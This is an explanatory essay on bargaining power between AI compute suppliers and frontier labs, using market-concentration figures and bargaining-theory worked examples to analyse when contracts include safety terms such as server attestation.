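# Bargaining power and safety terms in the supply of AI compute

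## Sellers, buyers and the three kinds of safety term

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It consists mainly of accelerators, which are chips that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel, and the memory, networking, buildings and electricity needed to run them. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general models. They buy or rent chips from compute suppliers, which include chip designers, cloud providers and data-centre owners.

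Contracts between labs and suppliers set prices, volumes and delivery dates. They can also contain safety terms, which are conditions meant to reduce harm from AI systems, or from the theft or misuse of models and chips. Whether a lab can obtain one depends partly on how much each side needs the other, which depends on how many other sellers and buyers there are.

### From chip design to the lab

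The supply chain starts with chip design. Nvidia designs the accelerators that dominate the market and sells them with networking equipment and software. AMD sells a competing line. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, install them in their own data centres and rent out time on them. Broadcom is less visible and helps companies such as Google turn their designs into chips a factory can make.

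The factory usually belongs to TSMC, of Taiwan, which fabricates the processor and then joins it to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside it, in a step called advanced packaging. Three firms make the memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. So the chip designers are buyers too, and Nvidia cannot promise a lab chips for which it has no memory. Nvidia's commitments to purchase supply and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, mostly because of multi-year memory agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

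Server makers assemble the chips into racks. Cloud providers buy the racks and sell access to them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds, and a newer group of AI clouds, CoreWeave among them, rents out little besides accelerators. The building may belong to another company. SB Energy, for instance, is to lease space for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment in Pike County, Ohio, to an OpenAI affiliate.

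Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, prefer to call the supply chain a network, because the same company can be upstream of a partner in one relationship and downstream of it in another. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to AI clouds and also commits to renting capacity back from them. Their dataset covers more than 13,000 public documents and about 9,700 organisations, but they warn that such documents leave out private deals. This matters here because it is much easier to find out who deals with whom than on what terms.

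### How concentrated the sellers are

The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each seller's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. United States merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture. For high-bandwidth memory:

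57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

10,000 ÷ 4,174 ≈ 2.4 equal-sized firms

The total comes from Akimitsu (2026), a study in *Artificial Intelligence* that measures every layer of the AI supply chain on this scale. The leading memory maker holds about 57 per cent. The split of the remainder into 22 and 21 per cent is inferred, and it reproduces the total. The figures below are for the 2025 market, as of July 2026.

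| Layer | Leading sellers | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | one firm, about 86% | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

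Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, only an analyst estimate that the leading firm, which must be Nvidia, has an 86 per cent share. The number in the table is 86 squared. The other 14 per cent could add at most 196, if a single rival held all of it, so the index lies between roughly 7,400 and 7,600. The main uncertainty is the 86 per cent itself. Google and Amazon put most of their own chips in their own data centres rather than selling them, so an estimate based on sales would miss them. A lab can still rent those chips, so Nvidia may have less power over labs than 86 per cent suggests.

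The cloud figure is probably wrong in the opposite direction. It is based on revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including storage and ordinary business computing, and Akimitsu classes it as a proxy for installed computing capacity. A lab that wants a hundred thousand of the newest accelerators on one site can choose from fewer than seven providers. It may have even fewer options in a year when providers have already rented out their capacity. The OECD lists demand that often exceeds supply as a common feature of AI compute markets.

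Concentration is not the same as market power. A firm can hold a large share because its product is better, and it can lose that share if buyers find it easy to leave. Economists including Carl Shapiro have made this objection to the index for years, as Akimitsu acknowledges. The reply is that the objection is strongest when the market is defined too broadly, whereas each layer in the table is a single step with few ready substitutes. This reply is convincing for lithography but less so for cloud services. For accelerators, its strength depends on how hard it is to move a lab's software from one chip to another.

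A concentrated seller can also harm its customers by raising prices or withholding supply. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ per cent. China produces almost all the world's gallium, but the metal is such a tiny part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise has little effect, and the danger is being unable to get any. Compute, by contrast, is one of a frontier lab's largest costs. If it were half of the total, a 10 per cent price rise would add 5 per cent to the lab's costs. A lab therefore has reason to fear both high prices and a refusal to supply, so any safety condition it asks for competes with its demands on price and delivery.

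### How concentrated the buyers are

Information about buyers is patchier, and the best of it comes from Nvidia's accounts. United States accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that brings in 10 per cent or more of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. Nvidia (2026) disclosed one such direct customer for the quarter to 26 July 2026, at 16 per cent, and three for the half-year, at 16, 15 and 13 per cent, or 44 per cent together. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) reports that three direct customers accounted for 14, 11 and 11 per cent of revenue in the next quarter, to 25 October. Nvidia put its revenue for that quarter at $115.8 billion.

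These shares are for direct customers, meaning firms that buy from Nvidia itself, and not for the labs. Direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators as well as some cloud providers and AI model makers. One server maker may assemble racks for a dozen clouds, and one cloud may buy through several server makers. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many server makers but no frontier labs are based, accounted for $27 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue in the July quarter, which is a rough indication of how much passes through such firms.

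Still, the disclosure rule allows a rough index for direct buyers. In the October quarter the three large customers contribute 14² + 11² + 11² = 438. Each of the others must be below 10 per cent, so the remaining 64 per cent of revenue can add at most about 616, for a total of no more than about 1,050. The index for sellers is above 7,000, so the market is far more concentrated among sellers than among direct buyers.

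The balance of power would look less lopsided if sales could be traced past the server makers to the final operators. Libnanews reports that very large cloud and internet companies, which Nvidia calls hyperscale customers, accounted for $60.1 billion of the October quarter's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales. That is a little over half of all Nvidia's revenue. If five companies made up the group, each would account for an average of about a tenth of Nvidia's sales, and losing any one of them would hurt Nvidia. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, whose combined purchases had almost tripled in a year.

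The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* says that Nvidia's sales depend increasingly on a handful of buyers, some of which may cut back, and that this gives Nvidia a good reason to invest in AI clouds and AI firms that could become new customers. Nvidia's filings do not show a steady rise in the shares of sales going to its largest direct customers. In the July quarter of 2025, two direct customers accounted for 23 and 16 per cent of sales; a year later, the filings listed only one, at 16 per cent. But these figures do not refute the claim either, because many direct customers are middlemen, and their shares can change while demand from the final buyers stays the same.

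There is no comparable figure for the labs themselves. Akimitsu reports an index of about 1,150 for frontier models, with the largest provider at 19 per cent, but it measures usage on OpenRouter, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models. A second index, based on which organisations produce frontier models, is about 490. These low figures do not show that the labs are many small buyers, because neither index measures purchases of compute. A developer that publishes many cheap models can score high on both and buy far less hardware than a lab that publishes one expensive model and serves it to hundreds of millions of people.

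### The cloud in between

Labs rent much of their computing capacity from cloud providers instead of buying chips directly from chipmakers. A lab that wants something from Nvidia may therefore have no contract with Nvidia in which to ask for it. The lab then has to persuade the cloud provider, and the cloud provider has to persuade Nvidia, perhaps through a server maker.

Buying through a cloud can help or hurt the lab. A big cloud buys for thousands of customers, so it has more bargaining power with a chip designer than most labs would have on their own. But it will press for a lab's safety condition only if the lab's business is worth more to it than what it would have to concede in return. The lab may also face a higher price. When two powerful sellers form a chain, each adds a margin, and the final buyer can pay more than a single integrated seller would have charged, which economists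 call double marginalisation.

Some suppliers also compete with the labs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out capacity and train models. Some own shares in the labs they supply, and Nvidia is a large investor too. Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) puts Nvidia's stakes in other companies of all kinds at $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026. A cloud provider that holds shares in a lab gains when the lab does well but may lose when the lab's models outsell its own. It is hard to predict which interest will prevail when the lab asks for a favour. According to the OECD, vertical integration and cross-holdings are both spreading along the supply chain.

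AI labs commonly obtain compute through an intermediary, but some do not. Google DeepMind gets TPUs from its parent company, which is more a matter of internal budgeting than bargaining. Some AI model makers buy directly from Nvidia, and several labs use more than one type of chip. For any given safety term, one therefore has to identify which contract would contain it.

### Names for markets of this shape

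A bilateral monopoly is a market with one seller and one buyer. Suppose a data-centre hall costs its owner $100 million a year to run, and only one lab can use it. The lab would earn $300 million a year from the hall and can find no other. Any rent between those two sums leaves both sides better off than no deal. Neither side can get a rival offer, so competition cannot narrow the range and the rent depends on bargaining.

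A market is a bilateral oligopoly when it has a few sellers and a few buyers, each large enough to affect the terms. Each side has a few alternatives, and one deal affects the next. Accelerators that a cloud has let to one lab are unavailable to another, and a discount for one customer gives the others a precedent to cite. The market in which labs rent large blocks of capacity from clouds fits this description well. The market for accelerators is closer to a single dominant seller facing several large buyers. Either market can turn into something like a bilateral monopoly once the parties have built a site around a particular lab.

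Buyer power is a buyer's ability to get better terms than a small buyer would. Countervailing power is buyer power that offsets the market power of sellers. A lab that gets a discount from one of fifty interchangeable landlords has buyer power, but it isn't countervailing because the landlord has no market power to offset. The lab's power is countervailing if it persuades a dominant chip designer to lower an inflated price. Neither kind of power necessarily benefits anyone else. A cloud that gets cheaper chips may pass the saving on to labs or keep it.

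### Three kinds of safety term

Safety terms differ in whose conduct they restrict and in who wants them. Most of the contracts are private, so the examples here are illustrations.

An own-use term applies to the capacity that the lab itself buys. For example, a lab might require every server it rents to prove that nobody has altered it, using a technique called attestation. A chip in the server holds a secret key from the time of its manufacture. When the server starts, the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the server's firmware and software and signs it with the key. The lab checks the signature and sends its model weights only if the fingerprint matches the one it expects. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief would want to copy. Such a term protects the lab's property as well as the public, so the lab has a commercial motive to pay for it.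 A cloud can offer this proof only if the chip designer has built the necessary functions into the chip.

An other-customer term restricts whom else the supplier serves, or how those customers use the chips. For example, a lab might ask its cloud provider not to rent large clusters of accelerators to any developer that refuses outside safety testing. The supplier loses revenue and the excluded developer loses capacity, while any benefit is shared by everyone, including rival labs that conceded nothing to get it. The excluded developer may itself be a rival of the lab, which gives the lab a selfish reason to make the request and competition authorities a reason to examine it. Cloud providers are better placed than chip designers to carry out such a term because they have ongoing relationships with their customers, whereas a chip designer that sells through server makers may not know who ends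 up with the chips.

A supplier-imposed term is one that the supplier places on the lab, such as a cloud provider's right to withdraw capacity if the lab runs a model that has failed an agreed safety test. Here the lab resists, or at least presses for precise wording and a notice period, but the more it depends on that one supplier, the less it can insist. The right is most useful to a supplier that still controls the machines, as a cloud provider does, because it can cut off access within minutes. A company that has sold its chips cannot take them back, although it can delay the next shipment. If the supplier also competes with the lab, a vaguely worded right would let it damage a competitor in the name of safety.

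The same rule can belong to different kinds of safety term, depending on how it entered the contract. Suppose a cloud provider's standard conditions forbid customers to train models above a certain size without an outside audit. This rule is a supplier-imposed term for every lab that signs the conditions. If one lab had made the rule a condition of its own business with the provider in order to bind the other labs, the rule would also be an other-customer term.

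## How one supplier and one lab settle price and safety terms

In the data-centre hall example, any rent between $100 million and $300 million would suit both sides. For years economists tended to think that theory could not narrow this kind of range, and that the price within it depended on the parties' "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). Nash gave a definite answer in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and economists still use a version of it.

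### Nash's rule

Nash imagined two rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences, and set conditions that their agreement ought to meet. No other feasible deal should be better for both. If the two are in the same position, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. The agreement should not depend on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction.

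The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. To prove this, we can rescale the two measures of satisfaction so that the deal with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No feasible deal can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and the first one would have a product larger than 1. If we add deals to make the list symmetrical, while still allowing no pair of gains to add up to more than 2, the rule must choose the best equal deal, which gives each party 1. Removing the added deals does not change that choice.

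At a rent of $200 million for the hall, the supplier and the lab each gain $100 million, and the product of their gains, in millions, is 10,000. At $240 million, the supplier gains $140 million and the lab gains $60 million, so the product is only 8,400. In Nash's model, bargainers who can pay each other choose the arrangement with the largest total gain and split that gain evenly.

Real suppliers and labs are rarely equals, so later economists gave each side a bargaining weight. If the supplier's weight is α, the lab's is 1 − α, and the parties maximise

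(supplier's gain)^α × (lab's gain)^(1 − α)

The two gains must add up to the joint surplus, which is what both parties together gain beyond their disagreement payoffs. The product is largest when the supplier's gain is α times that surplus. Hence:

supplier's payoff = its disagreement payoff + α × joint surplus

lab's payoff = its disagreement payoff + (1 − α) × joint surplus

### Where the weights come from

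*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling that Nash's rule leaves out. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. The two sides have a reason to agree because they lose something by waiting.

Suppose there is a surplus of 50 to divide, and each side values a gain one round later at 90 per cent of the same gain now. The side that makes the first offer proposes to keep 26.3 and give the other 23.7. If the other side refuses, it can make the same proposal a round later and keep 26.3, but that is worth only 23.7 now, so it may as well accept. Under fairly mild assumptions, this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on an empty threat, and they agree in the first round. The lab can ignore a supplier's claim that its offer is final unless the supplier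 would rather walk away after a refusal than keep bargaining.

The advantage of making the first offer disappears as the rounds get shorter, and the split then depends on relative patience. In the workshop slides *Bilateral Monopoly Revisited*, Toxvaerd (2025) lets offers cover both price and quantity and derives Nash's rule, with weights set by the two sides' discount rates. If the lab discounts the future at 9 per cent a month and the supplier at 1 per cent, the supplier's weight is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. A lab racing its rivals to train the next model is likely to be less patient than its supplier.

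The split also depends on the form of the delay cost. If each side loses a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage, Rubinstein's model gives all or nearly all of the surplus to the side with the smaller cost, even if the difference is tiny. A bargaining weight therefore summarizes the circumstances of a negotiation and is not a fixed trait of a company.

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared impatience and the risk that talks collapse as reasons to settle. In both cases, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes slight, provided the formula uses the right disagreement payoffs. These are what each side earns while talks continue if the pressure comes from impatience, and what each side would get after a collapse if it comes from that risk.

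### Bargaining over price alone or over the whole contract

What the parties bargain over also matters. Toxvaerd's full paper of the same name compares two cases from the earlier literature. In complete bargaining, the firms negotiate price and quantity together. In partial bargaining, they negotiate only the price, and one firm then chooses the quantity it prefers.

In this example, a supplier's total cost for q units of capacity is 20q + q², and a lab turns each unit into a service it can sell at a price of 100 − q. Toxvaerd's formulas give the results below, with the lab choosing the quantity in the partial case.

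| Lab's weight | Price, complete | Quantity, complete | Price, partial | Quantity, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76 | 20 | 70.7 | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 20 | 49.3 | 25.3 |

In complete bargaining, the quantity stays at 20, where joint profit reaches its maximum of 800, and the price only divides that profit. In partial bargaining, the price also determines how much the lab buys. When the bargaining weights are lopsided, the quantity is too high or too low, and joint profit falls to about 743. The two cases give the same result at a weight of 0.5 only because of the numbers chosen here. Adding a lump-sum payment can solve the problem, because the parties can then use the lump sum to divide the profit and the unit price to set the right quantity.

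Toxvaerd's model contains no safety terms, but they can replace quantity in its argument. If the supplier and the lab negotiate server security together with price, they have reason to choose the level of security that is best for them jointly. If they negotiate only the price, the supplier will choose the level that is best for itself.

The quantity that maximizes the supplier and lab's joint profit need not be best for anyone else. In the same example, total welfare, including that of the lab's customers, is highest at a quantity of 26.7. The strong lab in the last row buys 25.3, which lowers joint profit but is closer to the quantity that maximizes total welfare.

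### A worked example with a safety term

A lab wants a year's use of a block of accelerators. All figures are in millions of dollars. The capacity is worth 160 to the lab and costs the supplier 60 to provide. If the deal fails, the lab gets 20 and the supplier 30, so the joint surplus is

160 − 60 − 20 − 30 = 50

With equal weights, each side gains 25. The price is 115, the sum of the supplier's cost of 60, its disagreement payoff of 30 and its gain of 25.

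Now the lab asks for attestation on every server, which is an own-use term. Attestation costs the supplier 10 and is worth 16 to the lab. The lab's value rises to 176 and the supplier's cost to 70, so the joint surplus is 56. Each side now gains 28, and the price is 70 + 30 + 28 = 128. The price has risen by 13, which is 3 less than attestation is worth to the lab and 3 more than it costs the supplier.

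Both the supplier and the lab prefer the contract with the safety term, even when the supplier has nearly all the bargaining power (a weight of 0.9). At that weight, the price is 135 without the term and 150.4 with it.

| Supplier's weight | Attestation | Joint surplus | Price | Lab's payoff | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 50 | 115 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.5 | yes | 56 | 128 | 48 | 58 |
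| 0.9 | no | 50 | 135 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.9 | yes | 56 | 150.4 | 25.6 | 80.4 |

A powerful supplier has no reason to refuse a term if it can charge more for the term than the term costs it. A term that costs the supplier c and is worth v to the lab raises the price by c + α(v − c), where α is the supplier's bargaining weight. This increase lies between c and v, so if v is larger than c, there is a price at which both gain. When price can adjust freely, the parties therefore adopt a term if it raises their joint surplus, and bargaining weight determines how they split the gain.

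This also means a strong lab cannot get every term it might like. Suppose the lab considers letting an outside inspector see records of how it uses the capacity. The arrangement costs the supplier 10 and is worth 4 to the lab, which can show the inspector's findings to its customers, and 30 to the public. Society would gain 24, but the joint surplus of the two parties would fall from 50 to 44. No bargaining weight can make the term worthwhile to both of them, and even a lab with all the power would rather take a lower price.

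If the figures of 20 and 30 are rival offers that each party could take up by walking away, Nash's formula may be the wrong way to use them. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that such offers should not affect the deal unless a party would leave to accept one, and their experimental subjects behaved more as this theory predicts than as the usual method predicts. In the example, equally patient parties with no income during the talks would split the whole gain of 100 evenly. Each would get 50, which is more than either rival offer, and the price would be 110 instead of 115. With attestation, the price would be 123.

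If the supplier instead had a rival offer worth 60, the lab would have to match it. The price would be 120 without attestation and 130 with it, and the lab would keep all of the extra surplus of 6. The parties therefore adopt the term in both cases, but the price and who gains from the term differ.

### Where the result fails

In conventional law and economics, bargaining power affects only the price, but practitioners regularly use it to explain other terms (Choi and Triantis 2024, *How Bargaining Power Affects Non-Price Terms in Contracts*). Both views can be right, because the conventional result holds only under conditions that many negotiations do not meet.

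**Price cannot adjust.** In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. This reduces their total gain from 18 to 17, but it compensates Jack, because Bill gets much more from the rest of the swap. If they had money, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack instead.

Bargaining power affects safety terms most when neither side can use it to get more money, because a safety term can then transfer value in place of a payment. Suppose the price is fixed at 115, perhaps because the supplier charges all its customers the same, and the parties can apply attestation to any fraction of the servers. Nash's rule with equal weights gives attestation on 47 per cent of them. The lab gets none if the supplier's weight is 0.9, and attestation on every server if its own weight is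 0.9. If the parties had negotiated the inspection term instead of attestation, a lab with a weight of 0.9 would have got that in full too, even though it costs the supplier more than it is worth to the lab.

Settling the price before other terms may be common. Higbee, Jennejohn and colleagues (2026) observe that parties to large corporate transactions usually fix the core price early and negotiate most other provisions later, whereas in standard theory the price comes last. They argue that this order can be efficient because it encourages the parties to search for new contractual provisions. They also find more such innovation in merger agreements after a legal change in Delaware strengthened the practice. This finding comes from mergers rather than compute contracts, but if labs and suppliers negotiate in the same order, a lab that raises safety after agreeing on a price will have to offer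 a concession other than price.

The American Marketing Association's *A New Look at Power and Efficiency Theories in Contracting* (2019) argues that powerful firms distort the design of a contract only when uncertainty stops them from taking their gain through a fixed upfront price. The study tests this on research contracts and purchases of customised goods. The same problem may well arise in a contract for several years' use of chips that nobody has made yet.

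**Costs are private information.** Suppose the parties have agreed on a price for the capacity, and the lab makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer for attestation. The lab values attestation at 16 and thinks the supplier's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 10. If it offers 10, the supplier accepts in either case and the lab gains 6. If it offers 2, the supplier accepts half the time and the lab gains 14 when it does, for an average of 7. So the lab offers 2. If the supplier's cost is 10, it refuses, and the parties miss a joint gain of 6.

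If the supplier had made the offer and had known the lab's value, it would have asked for almost 16 and the lab would have agreed. In this example, the lab gets less safety because it has more power. The reverse can happen when the supplier makes the offer without knowing how much the lab values the term.

Choi and Triantis divide bargaining power into a lack of competition, the ability to dictate terms and the ability to commit not to renegotiate. The last of these matters in the example because the lab would like to come back with an offer of 10 after a refusal. A supplier that expects this will refuse an offer of 2 even if its cost is only 2.

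A supplier that has been paid for promising attestation can save 10 by not providing it. If the lab cannot find out, it should expect this and pay nothing extra for the promise. If the lab can check at a cost, the term is still worthwhile as long as checking costs less than the 6 that attestation adds to the joint surplus.

Suppose a supplier caught cheating loses the deal and gets only its disagreement payoff of 30. With equal bargaining weights, it earns 58 if it complies and 68 if it cheats unnoticed, so the lab must catch more than about 26 per cent of cheating for compliance to be more profitable. If the supplier's weight is only 0.1, it earns 35.6 by complying and 45.6 by cheating unnoticed, and the lab must catch more than about 64 per cent. The harder a lab pushes down the price, the less its supplier loses if it is caught breaking a promise. A contractual penalty could increase that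 loss, if the supplier will accept one and a court will enforce it.

**The term reduces the supplier's other sales.** Attestation on one lab's servers need not affect anyone else, but the cost of a term that covers other customers includes the profit the supplier loses on sales to them. If the term directly costs the supplier 10 and is worth 16 to the lab, the two will not agree to it once the lost profit exceeds 6. The supplier may also fear that other customers will demand the same treatment, which adds a cost that the lab cannot easily estimate.

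The rule about joint surplus still holds here if the sum includes every cost to the supplier. The greater problem is that the sum leaves out losses to the excluded customers. A lab might value such a term at 40 only because it removes a rival, and the two parties would then adopt it even if it made no one safer.

**The lab cannot afford what it values.** Nash's result for money assumes that an extra dollar is worth about the same however many one has already spent, which is doubtful for a lab that is short of cash and racing its competitors. Suppose the lab can raise no more money, and another dollar's worth of chips would bring it $1.80 in value. Even if the supplier charged only its cost of 10 for attestation, the lab would have to give up chips it values at 18 for a term it values at 16, so it would decline at every bargaining weight. Such a lab may sincerely want the term, but it will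 behave the same way as a lab that does not care about it.

### A lab that values the public's safety

The inspection term failed because the lab counted only its own benefit of 4. Some labs say that they also care about harm to others. Let λ be the amount the lab would give up to provide one dollar of benefit to the public. The term is then worth 4 + 30λ to the lab, and the parties adopt it if

4 + 30λ > 10, which means λ > 0.2

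A lab can change the outcome if it values each dollar of public safety benefit at more than 20 cents of its own profit (λ > 0.2). If the supplier also values that benefit, its λ adds to the lab's, and the sum must exceed 0.2. Several labs could also share the cost if competition law allowed them to demand the safety terms together.

Suppose the lab's λ is 0.5. The term is then worth 19 to the lab and raises the joint surplus by 9. With equal weights, the price rises by 14.5, from 115 to 129.5. Only 4 of the term's value to the lab is money, so the lab's profit falls by 10.5, while the supplier's rises by 4.5. If the supplier's weight is 0.9, the price rises by 18.1 and the lab's profit falls by 14.1. The parties adopt the term in both cases, but a lab willing to give up 45 of profit could pay for four such terms in the first case and only three in the second. Bargaining power therefore affects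 how much public safety a well-meaning lab can buy, even when it doesn't affect whether any single term is worth buying.

A lab known to care about safety will also pay more than one that hides its concern, because the supplier can charge for that concern as it would for anything else the lab values. If the lab hides it, the problem of private information returns, and the supplier may misjudge what the lab would pay. Outsiders also have trouble estimating how much a lab cares (λ). A lab benefits from appearing responsible to governments, customers and staff, so its public statements are weak evidence of what it would give up for safety in a negotiation.

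The lab's concern for the public can raise the price it pays even when no safety term is under discussion. Suppose that, if the deal fails, the supplier will rent the capacity to a careless developer who will cause 20 of harm to the public. A lab with a λ of 0.5 counts this as a loss of 10, so its disagreement payoff drops from 20 to 10. With equal bargaining weights, the price of the capacity alone rises from 115 to 120.

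## When few buyers can restrain few sellers

A large compute supplier bargains with several labs, and a lab may bargain with several suppliers. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that a market of this kind could work tolerably well. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he accepted that competition among American producers had weakened as industries became more concentrated, but he argued that new restraints had appeared "not on the same side of the market but on the opposite side" (quoted in Gaudin, *Vertical Bargaining and Retail Competition*, 2017). Powerful sellers had given their customers a reason to build power of their own, which Galbraith called countervailing power. His examples included a national grocery chain that won discounts from food producers and car makers that won them from steel producers, according to Snyder's *Countervailing Power* (2008).

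Critics soon pointed out that a buyer who wins a discount need not pass it on. George Stigler objected in 1954 that two powerful sides might share the monopoly profit. Whitney, whom Gaudin also quotes, warned in 1953 that a buyer big enough to force down its suppliers' prices might "achieve a similar power on the selling side". On this view, the public could face two strong companies in the chain instead of one.

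Some economists still believed that concentration among buyers was enough by itself to restrain sellers. In *Buyer Power in a Bilateral Duopoly Model*, Soldatos (1994) models two sellers facing two buyers, and the buyers pay less than many small buyers would, even when the sellers have the upper hand. But he fixes the price at which the buyers resell, so he cannot answer Stigler. His model also does not describe how any one buyer and seller reach a deal.

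### Many bargains at once

With one supplier and one lab, we can treat what each would get elsewhere as given. In a larger market, those alternatives depend on other negotiations. Horn and Wolinsky proposed a way to handle this in 1988. Each pair makes the deal that Nash's bargaining rule would give it, taking all the other deals as fixed. The market is in a Nash equilibrium when no pair wants to change its own deal while the others stay the same. Economists call the method "Nash-in-Nash" because this equilibrium is made up of Nash bargains.

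Björnerstedt and Stennek (2001), in *Bilateral Oligopoly*, derive the same outcome from rounds of offers and counter-offers. Each company sends a separate representative to every negotiation, and a representative cannot see what colleagues are offering elsewhere in the same round. When the parties lose very little by waiting another round, each pair agrees at once on the quantity that maximises its joint profit and splits the gain equally. The price is then

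price = ½ × (value of a unit to the buyer) + ½ × (cost of a unit to the seller)

Both terms are averages per unit of what the deal adds to the buyer's value and the seller's cost when every other deal goes ahead. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, in *Nash-in-Nash Bargaining*, give conditions under which a similar process among many buyers and sellers leads to roughly these prices.

As a result, different buyers can pay different prices for the same thing, and concentration need not reduce output. Each pair keeps adding units until the last one costs the seller as much as it is worth to the buyer. If every seller can deal with every buyer, total output is efficient, however few buyers and sellers there are. It can also be efficient when some pairs cannot trade. Three suppliers and four labs could reach the efficient outcome with only six of the twelve possible trading relationships, as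 long as they were the right six.

This partly supports Stigler. In the basic model, where buyers take the price of their own product as given, their bargaining power moves profit from sellers to buyers without benefiting anyone else. The efficiency result also depends on contracts that fix price and quantity together, and on everyone negotiating at the same time. A supplier that signs with one customer early may use up its cheapest capacity, so that a later customer pays more. This limitation matters for AI compute because labs sign large contracts at different dates.

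### Why a larger buyer can pay less or more

Suppose two labs each want one block of capacity from the same supplier, and each values it at 10. The first block costs the supplier 2 to provide and the second costs 6.

Each lab assumes that the supplier will serve the other lab anyway, so its own block is the additional one, which costs 6. The gain from the deal is 10 − 6 = 4, each side gets 2, and the lab pays 8. If the labs merge, a single negotiation covers both blocks, which are worth 20 and cost 8, so the gain is 12. The merged lab keeps 6 and pays 14, or 7 per block.

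If the costs are reversed, so that the first block costs 6 and the second costs 2, each separate lab bargains over a block that adds 2 to the supplier's costs, and pays 6. The merged lab still pays 7, because it can no longer assume that another buyer's order will cover the expensive first block.

| Cost of first and second block | Price, separate labs | Price per block, merged lab | Supplier's profit, separate labs | Supplier's profit, merged lab |
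|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 4, then 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, then 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The supplier provides two blocks in every row and the total gain is always 12, so merging only redistributes that gain. Economists usually state the rule in terms of total surplus. Size helps the buyer if each additional unit adds less surplus than the one before (a concave surplus function) and hurts the buyer if each adds more (a convex one).

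The example gives the two sides equal weight. If the supplier's bargaining weight is α, the discount from merging is

(1 − α) × (cost of the additional block − average cost of a block)

With costs of 2 and then 6, the discount is 1 when α is 0.5 but only 0.2 when α is 0.9, so this advantage of size is worth very little against a supplier that already takes nearly all the surplus.

The assumption that other deals stay fixed when one fails is rather artificial, since a supplier that lost one lab would surely talk to the other again. *Buyer Power and Mutual Dependency in a Model of Negotiations* (Inderst and Montez, 2019) describes an alternative approach in which a breakdown between one pair restarts the negotiations. With rising costs, the supplier in the example could then sell the remaining lab one cheap block for 6 and earn 4. This fallback lowers the separate labs' price from 8 to 7.33.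 With falling costs, the same method raises their price from 6 to 6.67. The merged lab pays 7 either way, so size still helps when costs rise and hurts when they fall, but the effect is only a third as large.

A lab's size might help it when it buys chips but hurt it when it commissions a data centre. The cost of designing an existing chip is already spent, so it does not affect the cost of supplying another unit. If the designer must outbid other companies for memory and packaging to increase production, each additional chip costs more to make, and a large order should get a discount. A data-centre owner that has yet to build must pay for land and a grid connection before it can serve anyone, so the first hall costs much more than the next few. A lab that takes the whole site cannot leave those initial costs to other tenants.

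A large buyer may also be cheaper to serve, as Snyder points out, because a supplier can ship everything to one warehouse. A discount that reflects this saving is not evidence of bargaining power. A cloud provider that charges less for ten thousand accelerators on one site than for the same number in small lots may just be passing on lower sales and support costs.

### Competition for a large order

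The discussion so far has assumed one supplier. In Snyder's 1996 model, two or more sellers collude tacitly, keeping prices high without an explicit agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war. A large order can disrupt this arrangement in a way that small orders do not.

Suppose two suppliers each earn a margin of 10 per unit, split every order equally, and value avoiding a price war at 30. On an order of 4 units, a supplier that slightly undercuts the other wins all 4 instead of 2 and gains about 20, which is not enough to justify a price war. On an order of 10 units, it would win 5 extra units and gain about 50, so it would cut its price. The suppliers can prevent this only by accepting a lower margin on large orders from the start. At a margin of 6, the extra 5 units bring in 30, so neither supplier gains by undercutting the other.

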